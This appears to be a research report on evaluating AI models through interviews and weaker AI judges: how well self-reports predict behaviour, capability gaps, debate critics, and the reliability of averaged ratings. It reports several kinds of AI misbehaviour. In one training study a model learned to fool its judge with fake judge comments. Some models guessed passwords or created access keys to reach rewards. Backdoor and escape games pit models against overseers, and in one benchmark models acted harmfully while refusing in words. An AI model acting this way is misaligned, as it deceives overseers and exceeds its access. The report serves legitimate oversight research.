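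The interviewer needs little skill for this, because it only has to change the introduction and compare the ratings. The design fails if the target works out that the same developer is behind every version. Outside organisations could ask some of the questions through ordinary user accounts, where the target has less reason to think its trainer is reading its answers.

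## Do a model's interview answers predict what it does?

A model's general descriptions of itself predict what it does poorly, though its answers about a specific behaviour are somewhat better predictors. A model can answer honestly, give the same answer in every interview, and still act differently from what it said.

Suppose a target model's interview answers describe it as careful with users' files, but it later deletes a folder that a user needed. The description may have been wrong, since training a model to call itself careful doesn't necessarily make it careful. The situations may also have differed. An interviewer who asks about deleting files draws attention to the risk, whereas at work the only warning might be one line in a long directory listing. Or "careful" may have been too general to predict what the model would do. When a disk is about to fill up, a careful assistant might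 delete an old folder or might refuse to touch it.

An interviewer can ask about more specific and realistic situations, but no wording of a question will give a model self-knowledge that it lacks.

### How well models know their own habits

Models often misreport even mundane habits. When a user wants to limit a child's tablet use, for example, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defined 23 such habits, including whether a model searches the web or states its assumptions. Models did 86 everyday tasks three times each, and a judge model labelled what they did. Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times.

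On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits. Picking answers at random would have matched 33.3%. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, the agreement is

(0.509 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.26

The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was right about 16 of its 23 habits. Claude Opus 5 was right about 13, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 8, no better than random guessing. Random guessing is a lenient standard, because someone who knew what most models do could probably beat it without knowing anything about the particular model.

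The models did have stable habits to report. When Song and colleagues randomly split the tasks in half, a model's profile on one half was closest to its own profile on the other half about 90% of the time. Even a profile based on a tenth of the tasks, or about nine, was enough to identify the right model 80% of the time.

The set-up gave the models no obvious reason to lie about web searches, so most of the errors probably come from poor self-knowledge. Larger models weren't consistently more accurate, so a developer can't assume that a stronger target will describe itself better. Haiku 4.5 was the smallest and least accurate of the Claude models, but the smallest of Google's three Gemma models was the most accurate of its family.

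### Broad traits

The gap is wider for personality questionnaires. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one questionnaire on five broad traits and another on self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- To measure risk-taking, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones cost points.
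- To measure stereotyping, it matched words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
- To measure honesty, it answered factual questions and said how confident it was, then reviewed the answer and rated its confidence again.
- To measure sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion attached.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68% and the largest Qwen model in 82%, though only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

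Han and colleagues also found that telling the models to be agreeable changed how they described themselves much more than how they behaved. They used logistic regression to test how well each score predicted which runs had received this instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds that a run had received it by e^β. For self-rated agreeableness, β was 3.95, so the odds rose about 52-fold. For sycophantic behavior, β was 0.03, so the odds rose by 3%. With other wordings of the instruction, β for sycophancy was still only 0.32 at most.

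This is strong evidence against personality questionnaires, but weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge. A model might know that it gives in to users without showing the link between agreeableness and giving in that is found in people. Broad traits also predict specific behaviours poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

### Specific intentions

Several of the same researchers then tried better questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the behaviour itself, for instance whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

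The models answered the questions and did the task either in one conversation or in two, with no record of the first in the second. The table shows the average correlation between the answers and the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

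The broad personality traits never scored above 0.07 in predicting the model's behavior on the first three tasks, even within one conversation. Specific questions clearly predict it better, at least when the answer is still in the model's context.

For sycophancy, the model's self-reports no longer predicted its behaviour once it couldn't see its own answers. Its self-reports stayed fairly stable between the two set-ups (0.59), but its behaviour did not (−0.02). The interview itself had made the two match, because a model that has just said it will stand its ground tends to do so for the rest of the conversation. An assessor who runs the behavioural test in that same conversation will therefore overestimate how well the interview predicts behaviour, so the test should be run in a new one.

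On stereotyping, models showed more bias when they stated a stronger intention to avoid it, including in separate conversations. A developer who had measured this relationship could treat the stated intention as a warning sign, but one who took it at face value would be worse off than if they had not asked.

Over all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across conversations. Haiku 4.5 is also the model that did no better than guessing about its everyday habits, so accurate self-reports on one subject don't guarantee them on another. The correlations also come from runs of the same model under different settings, so a developer can't use them to tell whether a model that claims to be more honest than its predecessor really is.

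### Preferences and choices

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that self-reports did predict choices. Five older models, including GPT-4o, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they had to choose one of two tasks and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average than the rejected one. When it chose differently the second time, its ratings of the two tasks didn't differ significantly. Ratings also had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of the work, as scored by a judge model.

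The ratings may have predicted the models' choices because they were about the same tasks the models later chose between. But the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting from one to a billion. Most people could guess which of those a model would prefer and do well, whereas choices between similar tasks are harder to predict.

Eleos AI conducted 259 manual interviews with two intermediate versions of Claude Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. According to Eleos's summary, which Anthropic included in the model's system card, Mythos Preview was largely consistent about which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks, its stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

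Pressure from the interviewers is an unlikely explanation, since Eleos found the model much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on such topics. The model's account of itself also closely followed the part of Anthropic's constitution that describes Claude's nature. The model may likewise have learned to say that it likes creative, complex work. The summary gives no figure for how weak the prediction was, so readers can't compare it directly with the 12 points in the older models.

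One of the model's answers matched its behavior much better. In the interviews it said it did some kinds of work only reluctantly, and one version named "corporate positivity-speak" as an example. When Eleos tested this, the model wrote such text without protest if a user simply asked for it. If it learned that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these requests but still did other mundane tasks.

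Ordinary use would not have revealed this reluctance, because users don't usually say they are indifferent to their own requests. The interview suggested the reluctance, and a staged choice confirmed it. A weaker interviewer could also find it this way, since it only has to notice a specific claim and pass it on for testing.

### Imagined situations and real ones

Many assessments involve asking a model what it would do in a described situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers may not carry over to *agents*, models equipped with software that lets them act. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it will. An agent in this position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety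 policy, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and think of copying itself, before it faced the choice described in the questionnaire.

The questionnaire can therefore be wrong in either direction. A model might say it would copy itself but never notice the chance, or say it wouldn't but end up doing so through a series of small technical steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open.

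A model's general statements don't reliably predict even what it says about concrete cases. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items into more than 2,000 requests for advice. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged this case advised waiting, but Grok 4 said to book.

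Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their advice, using only cases that divided people. All 25 models had rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This alone doesn't prove a contradiction, because the middle of a rating scale isn't equivalent to an even split of recommendations. But the self-ratings also often failed to show which models were more impulsive. The study measured advice to users, and a model that recommends impulsive choices to others might be more careful with its own actions.

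A model can also say one thing and do another within a single case. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model used its tools substantively. In 8.57% of them, according to a judge model, it took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The models differed greatly. Llama 4 Scout did this in half of its 272 cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never used their tools substantively. An interview produces only text, and anyone who read only the text would have counted the cases with harmful actions as refusals.

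*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model to judge, as an outside observer, whether an action is right, then puts the model in the same scenario as the agent and records what it does. The difference between its judgment and its action is the *judgment-action gap*. This design would suit a weak interviewer, who doesn't need to know the right answer to a hard moral question because the test compares the model's actions with its own judgment. A small gap shows consistency rather than good character, because a model can have bad standards and live up to them.

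### What an hour of conversation leaves out

In one experiment with people, a long interview didn't help a judge predict their answers to dilemmas at all, even though it should provide more information than a questionnaire. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a DeepSeek model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked each person ten open questions about psychological themes, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Afterwards the participants answered 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer, such as everyday versions of the trolley problem. GPT-5 read the transcripts and tried to predict the participants' answers.

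GPT-5 was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% of the time when it knew nothing about the person. Assuming that each person would answer like the majority was right 40.7% of the time. The margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. For the 26 participants who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, GPT-5 did about as well with those answers (39.4%) as with the answers to the tailored questions (40.2%).

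To find out why GPT-5 made errors, Su and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 examine its 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. In the remaining 68 cases, GPT-5 had overlooked the evidence, failed to combine it or drawn the wrong conclusion.

We can use these figures to separate errors in eliciting evidence from errors in judging it. GPT-5 made 782 predictions on these dilemmas and got 329 right, or 42%. If it had also got those 68 right, its total would have been 397, or 51%, so by this estimate a flawless reader of the same transcripts would still have been wrong about half the time. No human checked the auditor's labels, but a second model from another company attributed an even larger share of the errors, about 90%, to missing evidence.

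Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts without knowing anyone's choices and found relevant evidence for 52% of the predictions. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's actual choice only 35% of the time, while the majority answer was right 48% of the time. Evidence can be relevant without settling the choice, as when someone says they value loyalty but doesn't say whether they would report a friend for cheating.

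The interviews were better at revealing personality. When GPT-5 had two guesses at a person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular classification with 16 types, adding the follow-ups raised its success rate from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits rather than how they make decisions.

Other research on simulating people is mixed. Su and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2024), who found that models could use two-hour AI interviews to reproduce people's survey answers nearly as well as the variation in people's own answers allows. They also cite a preregistered comparison by Deng and colleagues (2026), which found that adaptive AI interviews predicted marketing ratings no better than fixed questionnaires did. Interviews thus seem to predict other statements of attitude better than they predict hard choices, and the conversational format isn't an advantage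 in itself.

Applying this to AI models requires some caution. The interviewees were people, and their answers to the dilemmas were hypothetical, so the experiment didn't test how they acted. A developer also isn't limited to one hour, so it can give a model thousands of dilemmas and use some of its answers to predict the rest, as Smolin and Wilder did with medical judgments.

### Which questions to ask

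A model's general description of itself is the weakest kind of evidence about what it will do. Its answer to "Are you honest?" shows what it has learned to say about honesty, and the studies of broad traits give little reason to think the answer also predicts its behavior.

A hypothetical question is better if it is specific and closely resembles the situation that matters. "Would you tell a user about a failed test if they were about to present the work to a client?" gives the model a definite choice, unlike "Do you value transparency?" The answer is still only the model's prediction of its own behaviour, and for behaviour that depends on context as much as sycophancy does, it may be useless for predicting what the model does in the next conversation.

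Questions about past conduct work reasonably well in structured hiring interviews, but most models remember nothing of earlier conversations. If a target is asked for an example of a mistake it admitted, it will probably invent one or describe what it thinks it usually does. When the interviewer has a log to check the answer against, as in the database example, such questions mainly test candour. They may not reveal much even about people, who do remember. One of Su and colleagues' fixed follow-ups asked for a rule and an occasion when the participant had broken it, and the fixed questions as a group didn't improve the predictions.

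The best evidence is an actual choice with consequences, such as Eleos's offer of work that the model was free to decline. This evidence doesn't depend on the model knowing itself. But one choice may not predict another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large human study by Frey and colleagues (2017), in which different behavioural tests of risk-taking correlated only weakly with one another. Someone who gambles on cards may be cautious with savings. A developer that wants to know whether a model will take risks with customers' data should therefore stage several choices about customers' data instead of relying on a card game.

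A weak interviewer can help choose which decisions to test the target on. It can collect the target's specific claims about itself and write down what each one implies the target will do. Those predictions can then be tested in separate conversations where the target has to make a decision.

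## How large a capability gap can an AI judge tolerate?

An AI judge can tolerate a large capability gap if it can check the evidence without redoing the target's work, but only a very small one otherwise. Researchers haven't found a fixed limit. In one experiment, a judge that could solve only an eighth of the puzzles became much better at marking a stronger model's solutions with help. In another, a model did little better than chance when judging its own answers. Most of this research concerns mathematics, programming and games, so it offers only indirect evidence about judging character.

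### When judging is easier than producing

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. This can take many attempts, but anyone who is told a rule can check it against the examples.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this advantage on these puzzles and on competitive programming problems. Five models solved 60 to 74% of the problems, but were right 76 to 91% of the time when they checked proposed solutions. A checker that approved everything would have been right about as often as the models solved the problems, so only the accuracy above that rate reflects real checking.

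Judging an answer stops being easier than producing one when the judge has to solve the problem itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mathematics, where the judge had to decide whether a problem's final answer was correct. A mistake in the working didn't prove the answer wrong, because a flawed argument can arrive at the right number. To be sure, the judge had to work out the answer itself.

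A weak judge is better placed to catch a target that lies about what it did than one that deliberately holds back. The judge can check in the log whether the target ran the tests it says it ran. But if the target says it couldn't make a program any faster, the judge has to know whether a faster version was possible.

### Benchmarks for AI judges

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* on the assumption that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer difficult questions several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This produced 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Judges saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and got no credit if they contradicted themselves.

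GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, although it was judging its own answers and so faced no capability gap. The test was unusually hard for GPT-4o because Tan and colleagues had chosen questions on which it was unreliable, and current judges are far more capable. But the result shows that a judge can fail even without a capability gap if the question is too hard for it. An interviewer should therefore prefer questions whose answers the judge can check.

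Judges can also go out of date. Developers often train a small model to judge, using answers from the models available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges can judge newer models' answers. They trained three judge models, each in three different ways, on answers from older models that solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. They then had them judge answers from newer models that solved 42 to 50%. The judges' accuracy fell in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

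That loss is modest, given that the newer models were about twice as good at the problems. Some of it may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than judges trained on the older models' answers, so unfamiliarity probably contributed too. A developer could reduce that part of the loss by training an older judge on examples of the new model's answers with known verdicts.

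The judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. This matters for interviews with improvised follow-ups, where many questions will be new to the judge.

### Four games between overseers and targets

Engels and colleagues studied the capability gap more directly, by having models of different strengths play against each other. In each game, one side tries to catch or stop the other. Every model received separate ratings as an overseer and as a target on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If O is the overseer's rating and T the target's, the overseer's chance of winning is

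P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((T − O)/400))

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. If the target's rating is 400 points higher, the overseer's chance is 9%.

The researchers measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The researchers then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general capability.

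| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a more capable target | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | Large benefit | Smaller benefit | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Benefit | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Almost none | Large benefit | 10.0% |
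| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Benefit | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% in the last column is barely better than no oversight, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. An overseer acting at random would almost never win the other games, so debate's much higher figure doesn't show that it is safer.

All four figures are also extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the researchers extended their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. No one can convert these points into Epoch AI's index, so we can't use the figures to estimate how Opus 4.7 would fare against Mythos 5.1.

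The percentages are for a whole chain of oversight, in which every step has to succeed, and they assume the best number of steps. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability, and that the game favours the overseer by s points when the two sides are equally capable. With a total gap of g points split into n steps, the chance of success is

P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − s)/400))]ⁿ

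When g is 400 and the game favours neither side (s = 0), oversight succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two steps, using an intermediate model. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, the success rates are 50% and 58%. An intermediate model therefore helps only if the overseer already has enough of an advantage. A developer is more likely to gain by first increasing that advantage, for example by giving the overseer better records.

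### Why the games differ

In Backdoor Code, the target alters a program so that it passes its normal tests but gives a wrong result on one secret input. The overseer then judges whether the program contains such a flaw. More capable targets won more often because they produced more alterations that worked. A working alteration from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the overseer than one from a weaker model.

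The 10% estimate may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the target's advantage keeps growing at the same rate, but a model that already produces a working flaw every time can gain only by hiding it better. Even the strongest targets in the study succeeded only about half the time against the weakest overseers. But the programs were short, and the flaws were often obvious to people. A current model working across many files could probably hide a flaw much better.

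In Wargames, each side proposed five actions a month for five simulated months, and a third model decided what happened. The target's capability made little difference, so the low success rate must come mostly from rules that favour the target. Engels and colleagues found that strong and weak targets used similar strategies, which may explain why the stronger ones didn't win more often.

Mafia is the closest of the four to a character interview, because the overseers have to work out from conversation whether someone is hiding something. Five villagers and one secret Mafia member talk and vote to eliminate a suspect, and the Mafia member eliminates someone each night. In one game, a villager described how she would act if she were the Mafia and asked another player, who was the Mafia, what she would do differently. The Mafia player replied that the question seemed designed to make her fail.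 The same model played both parts, so the Mafia player recognised and avoided the trap without any advantage in capability.

Models' ability to detect deception improved faster with capability than their ability to deceive. If that also holds for interviews, a developer that keeps the gap constant across generations should get better at catching deceptive targets. However, the villagers knew that one player was lying and could compare the players, while a judge of character doesn't know whether the target is hiding anything. Engels and colleagues also told the targets to deceive, so the game measures how well models lie rather than whether they are inclined to.

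### A critic for a weak judge

A stronger model can help a weak judge by looking for mistakes. In *debate*, one model defends an answer and another may challenge it before the judge decides. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed.

Early results on debate were mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges with stronger debaters on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic, and found that debate had little or no benefit when the judge could see all the relevant information.

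Elasky and colleagues returned to that harder case in 2026. A stronger model proposed a solution and then, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The first two pairs in the table worked on ARC-AGI-2 and the others on programming.

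| Target and critic | Judge | Solved by target | Solved by judge | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

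The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The size of the gap doesn't determine whether debate helps. Two of the programming pairs had almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 percentage points), but debate helped only one of the two judges.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge had no better critic to learn from, and it usually stopped checking once a critic was present. It worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, compared with 16 to 31% when it could read a critic's opinion. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters more.

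The main benefit was that judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not help as much as a critic. One objection produced nearly all of the gain, and further rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

For a character interview, a developer could have a critic read the transcript once and point to specific contradictions, then have the judge look up each one. A weak judge can check a criticism like "The target says it never used the backup, but the log records a restore at 14:05," whereas it can only repeat an opinion like "The target seems evasive."

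### When a model learns to please the judge

A judge that is good enough to measure a model may still be too weak to train it. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, and the model being trained soon surpassed the judge.

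Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, partly by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A critic trained alongside the model largely prevented this decline. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak.

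The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The model fooled this judge sooner. When the model could reply to the critic, the model's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and a critic. Such rebuttals hadn't helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but those measured only single verdicts and involved no training.

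The critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Limiting objections to 150 words or fewer stopped this. But when the judge was weak, the critic still invented quotations and claimed that the model had misread the question. A program that checks every quotation against the transcript would catch the invented ones.

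Most interviews don't train the target. But a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it interviews well applies pressure similar to training, and may end up with a model that is better at pleasing that judge. A capability gap that is safe in a single assessment may therefore be unsafe when the developer uses the result to shape the model.

### A small model as recruiter

In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a weak model as both interviewer and judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, chose a team of four from a pool of 10 or 32 candidate models. It asked each candidate four questions, choosing a different topic for each from a list of five: reasoning, programming, factual knowledge, honesty about uncertainty, and open conversation. The researchers told it to set traps, such as a false premise or a question that tempts the candidate to bluff.

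The interviewer then rated each transcript on an anchored scale from 1 to 10. In the smaller pool, every candidate got 9 or 9.5, although their answers clearly differed in quality. Cao and colleagues solved this by showing the interviewer up to ten anonymous transcripts side by side and telling it to look for differences. Comparing transcripts may be easier for a weak judge than rating them one at a time, but a judge told to find differences will produce a ranking even when the differences don't matter.

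To test whether interviews would keep out malicious models, the researchers replaced up to six of ten candidates with models that others had trained to misbehave. These models had harmless-sounding descriptions, and choosing by description did about as well as choosing at random. Interviewing produced teams with a higher share of ordinary models than any other method did.

This is encouraging, but the interviews mainly measured ability. The malicious models may have been rejected because they gave worse answers, in which case a malicious model that answered well would have been hired. Only one of the five topics concerned honesty, and the interviewer could ask only four questions, so it always had to leave one topic out.

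The experiment also involved hardly any capability gap, because the ordinary candidates in both pools were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the interviewer's own base model. Even so, the interviews were an inconsistent guide to ability. On grade-school mathematics, teams the interviewer chose from the pool of 10 beat the average random team under all four methods of working together. Teams it chose from the pool of 32 did worse than the average random team under all four, though the random teams' results varied widely.

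### More computation for the weaker model

A developer can also give a weak model more time, which helped Anthropic's weaker models find more of the loopholes in its training tasks. For example, some tasks began at a login screen but supplied no password, and models in training could earn rewards by guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, creating new access keys.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more loopholes the weaker models found, so it is unclear how much of the gap the extra computation closed. The models' weakness also wasn't the only reason loopholes were missed. Anthropic had improved its checks over time but hadn't rechecked older tasks. When it later tested its released models on similar login screens, all of them tried to obtain a password in every run, so guessing one doesn't seem to require the newest model.

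*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives indirect support. It reports that every model tested exploited flaws in its instructions more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the effect varied between tasks. A model that thinks for longer seems to find some shortcuts it would otherwise miss. Conversely, when the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had less room to reason, the model in training fooled it sooner.

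Extra computation probably helps most when the weak model can tell whether it has succeeded. A model looking for loopholes can try thousands of ideas and keep those that earn the reward. An investigator that can rewind a conversation has a similar advantage when it is trying to make the target delete a file. The advantage is smaller when it is looking for subtle dishonesty, because it may not recognise a dishonest answer.

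### What a gap does to eliciting and to judging

Nobody has yet varied the capability gap separately for the interviewer and the judge when assessing character. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from the experiments above and from research on people, in whom intelligence is only weakly linked to judging character well.

A capability gap probably does limited harm when the judge has logs and clear definitions of the traits. Singh and colleagues' judges scored only a few points lower on much stronger models, and in Backdoor Code the stronger targets' flaws were no harder to spot. The main counterevidence is that Fable 5.2's explanations for cheating were plausible enough to make peralice doubt a correct verdict. A judge that relies on the target's explanations may therefore fail at a gap that a judge who checks the code would handle with little trouble.

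A capability gap probably hurts eliciting more than judging, at least for misconduct that takes skill. A weak interviewer can test for flattery by showing the target a bad poem. It is less likely to set up a task with a shortcut that only the target would notice, and without such a task, the transcript can't show whether the target would take the shortcut. A critic can't help, because it can only assess what is in the transcript. More computation helps somewhat by letting the interviewer try more situations.

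If this inference is right, a developer with limited access to a strong, trusted model should use it to design the situations and a weaker model to check the results against the logs. Researchers could test the inference on models with planted faults, such as those in AuditBench. If it holds, replacing the interviewer with a weaker model should cause more missed faults than replacing the judge with that same model.

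## How much do more interviews and more interviewers help?

Averaging over many interviews quickly reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every interviewer makes. Weak models are usually cheap, so a developer can easily run thousands of interviews. Their results will agree closely, and the developer may mistake that agreement for accuracy.

### Repeating the interview

A rating from one interview depends partly on luck, such as whether the interviewer happened to think of a good follow-up. If the luck varies from one interview to the next, most of it cancels out in an average. The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average over k interviews when a single interview has reliability r:

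reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single interview has a reliability (r) of 0.4, the average of four interviews has a reliability of 0.73, and the average of 25 has 0.94. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about 25 times on each question, so the average would have been stable even if each interview was fairly unreliable.

A starting value of 0.4 is realistic for job interviews. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a meta-analysis with a combined sample of 32,428, reports an average reliability of 0.44 when different interviewers saw the candidate separately and 0.74 when they sat on the same panel. Panel members hear the same answers, so a candidate who has a bad day does badly with all of them, and their agreement is weak evidence of how the candidate would do on another day. Several AI judges reading one transcript also see the same answers, so ten judges of one interview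 are a poor substitute for ten interviews.

### An error that never averages out

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how stable an average is, whatever the interviews are measuring. Suppose that many interviewers rate many targets for honesty, and all of them overrate targets that write fluently. With invented numbers, let 0.4 of the variance in a single rating come from real honesty, 0.2 from this shared bias and 0.4 from noise, with all three unrelated to one another. Averaging k interviews shrinks only the noise:

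reliability = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4/k)

correlation with honesty = √(0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4/k))

| Interviews | Reliability | Correlation with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The developer can calculate the reliability from the ratings alone, but needs to know how honest the targets really are to calculate the ratings' correlation with honesty. A reliability of 0.97 looks excellent, but the developer couldn't tell from the ratings that a third of the agreement between interviews comes from the targets' fluency.

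If one model conducts all the interviews, its quirks don't average out either. Suppose half of the noise in the example comes from quirks that an interviewer repeats in every interview. Scores from 25 interviews by one model would then correlate 0.70 with honesty, compared with 0.79 for five models conducting five each. Spreading the interviews over several models takes little extra effort and helps if the models have different quirks.

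### Experts who favour the side that hired them

Trained people can share a bias without noticing it. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored offenders' risk from the same case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a random prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a random defence expert about 73% of the time.

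According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the prosecution's experts scored all three main cases about three points higher than the defence's experts did on one of the two instruments, Hare's 40-point psychopathy checklist. In nearly a third of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the case more than six points higher. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, which relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. Factual items are probably less open to bias than items such as charm or remorse.

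In real trials, lawyers might choose experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that the experiment rules this out because it assigned experts to sides at random. They also report that the experts knew about bias in general but often didn't recognize their own, so asking an AI judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help.

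These experts never met the offenders, so the bias came entirely from judging. Fifty experts on the same side could agree with one another and all be biased in the same direction. A developer can check for a similar effect in AI judges by telling half of them that the developer commissioned the assessment and the other half that a critic did, then comparing their scores on the same transcripts. If the scores differ between the two halves, the stated client is influencing them. Even if the scores match, the judges may still share another bias.

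### Judges that favour similar models

AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). They measured similarity by how much two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84.

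Part of this is legitimate, because a model that resembles a good judge is often good itself. But when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation, which tended to be higher for small judges, was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

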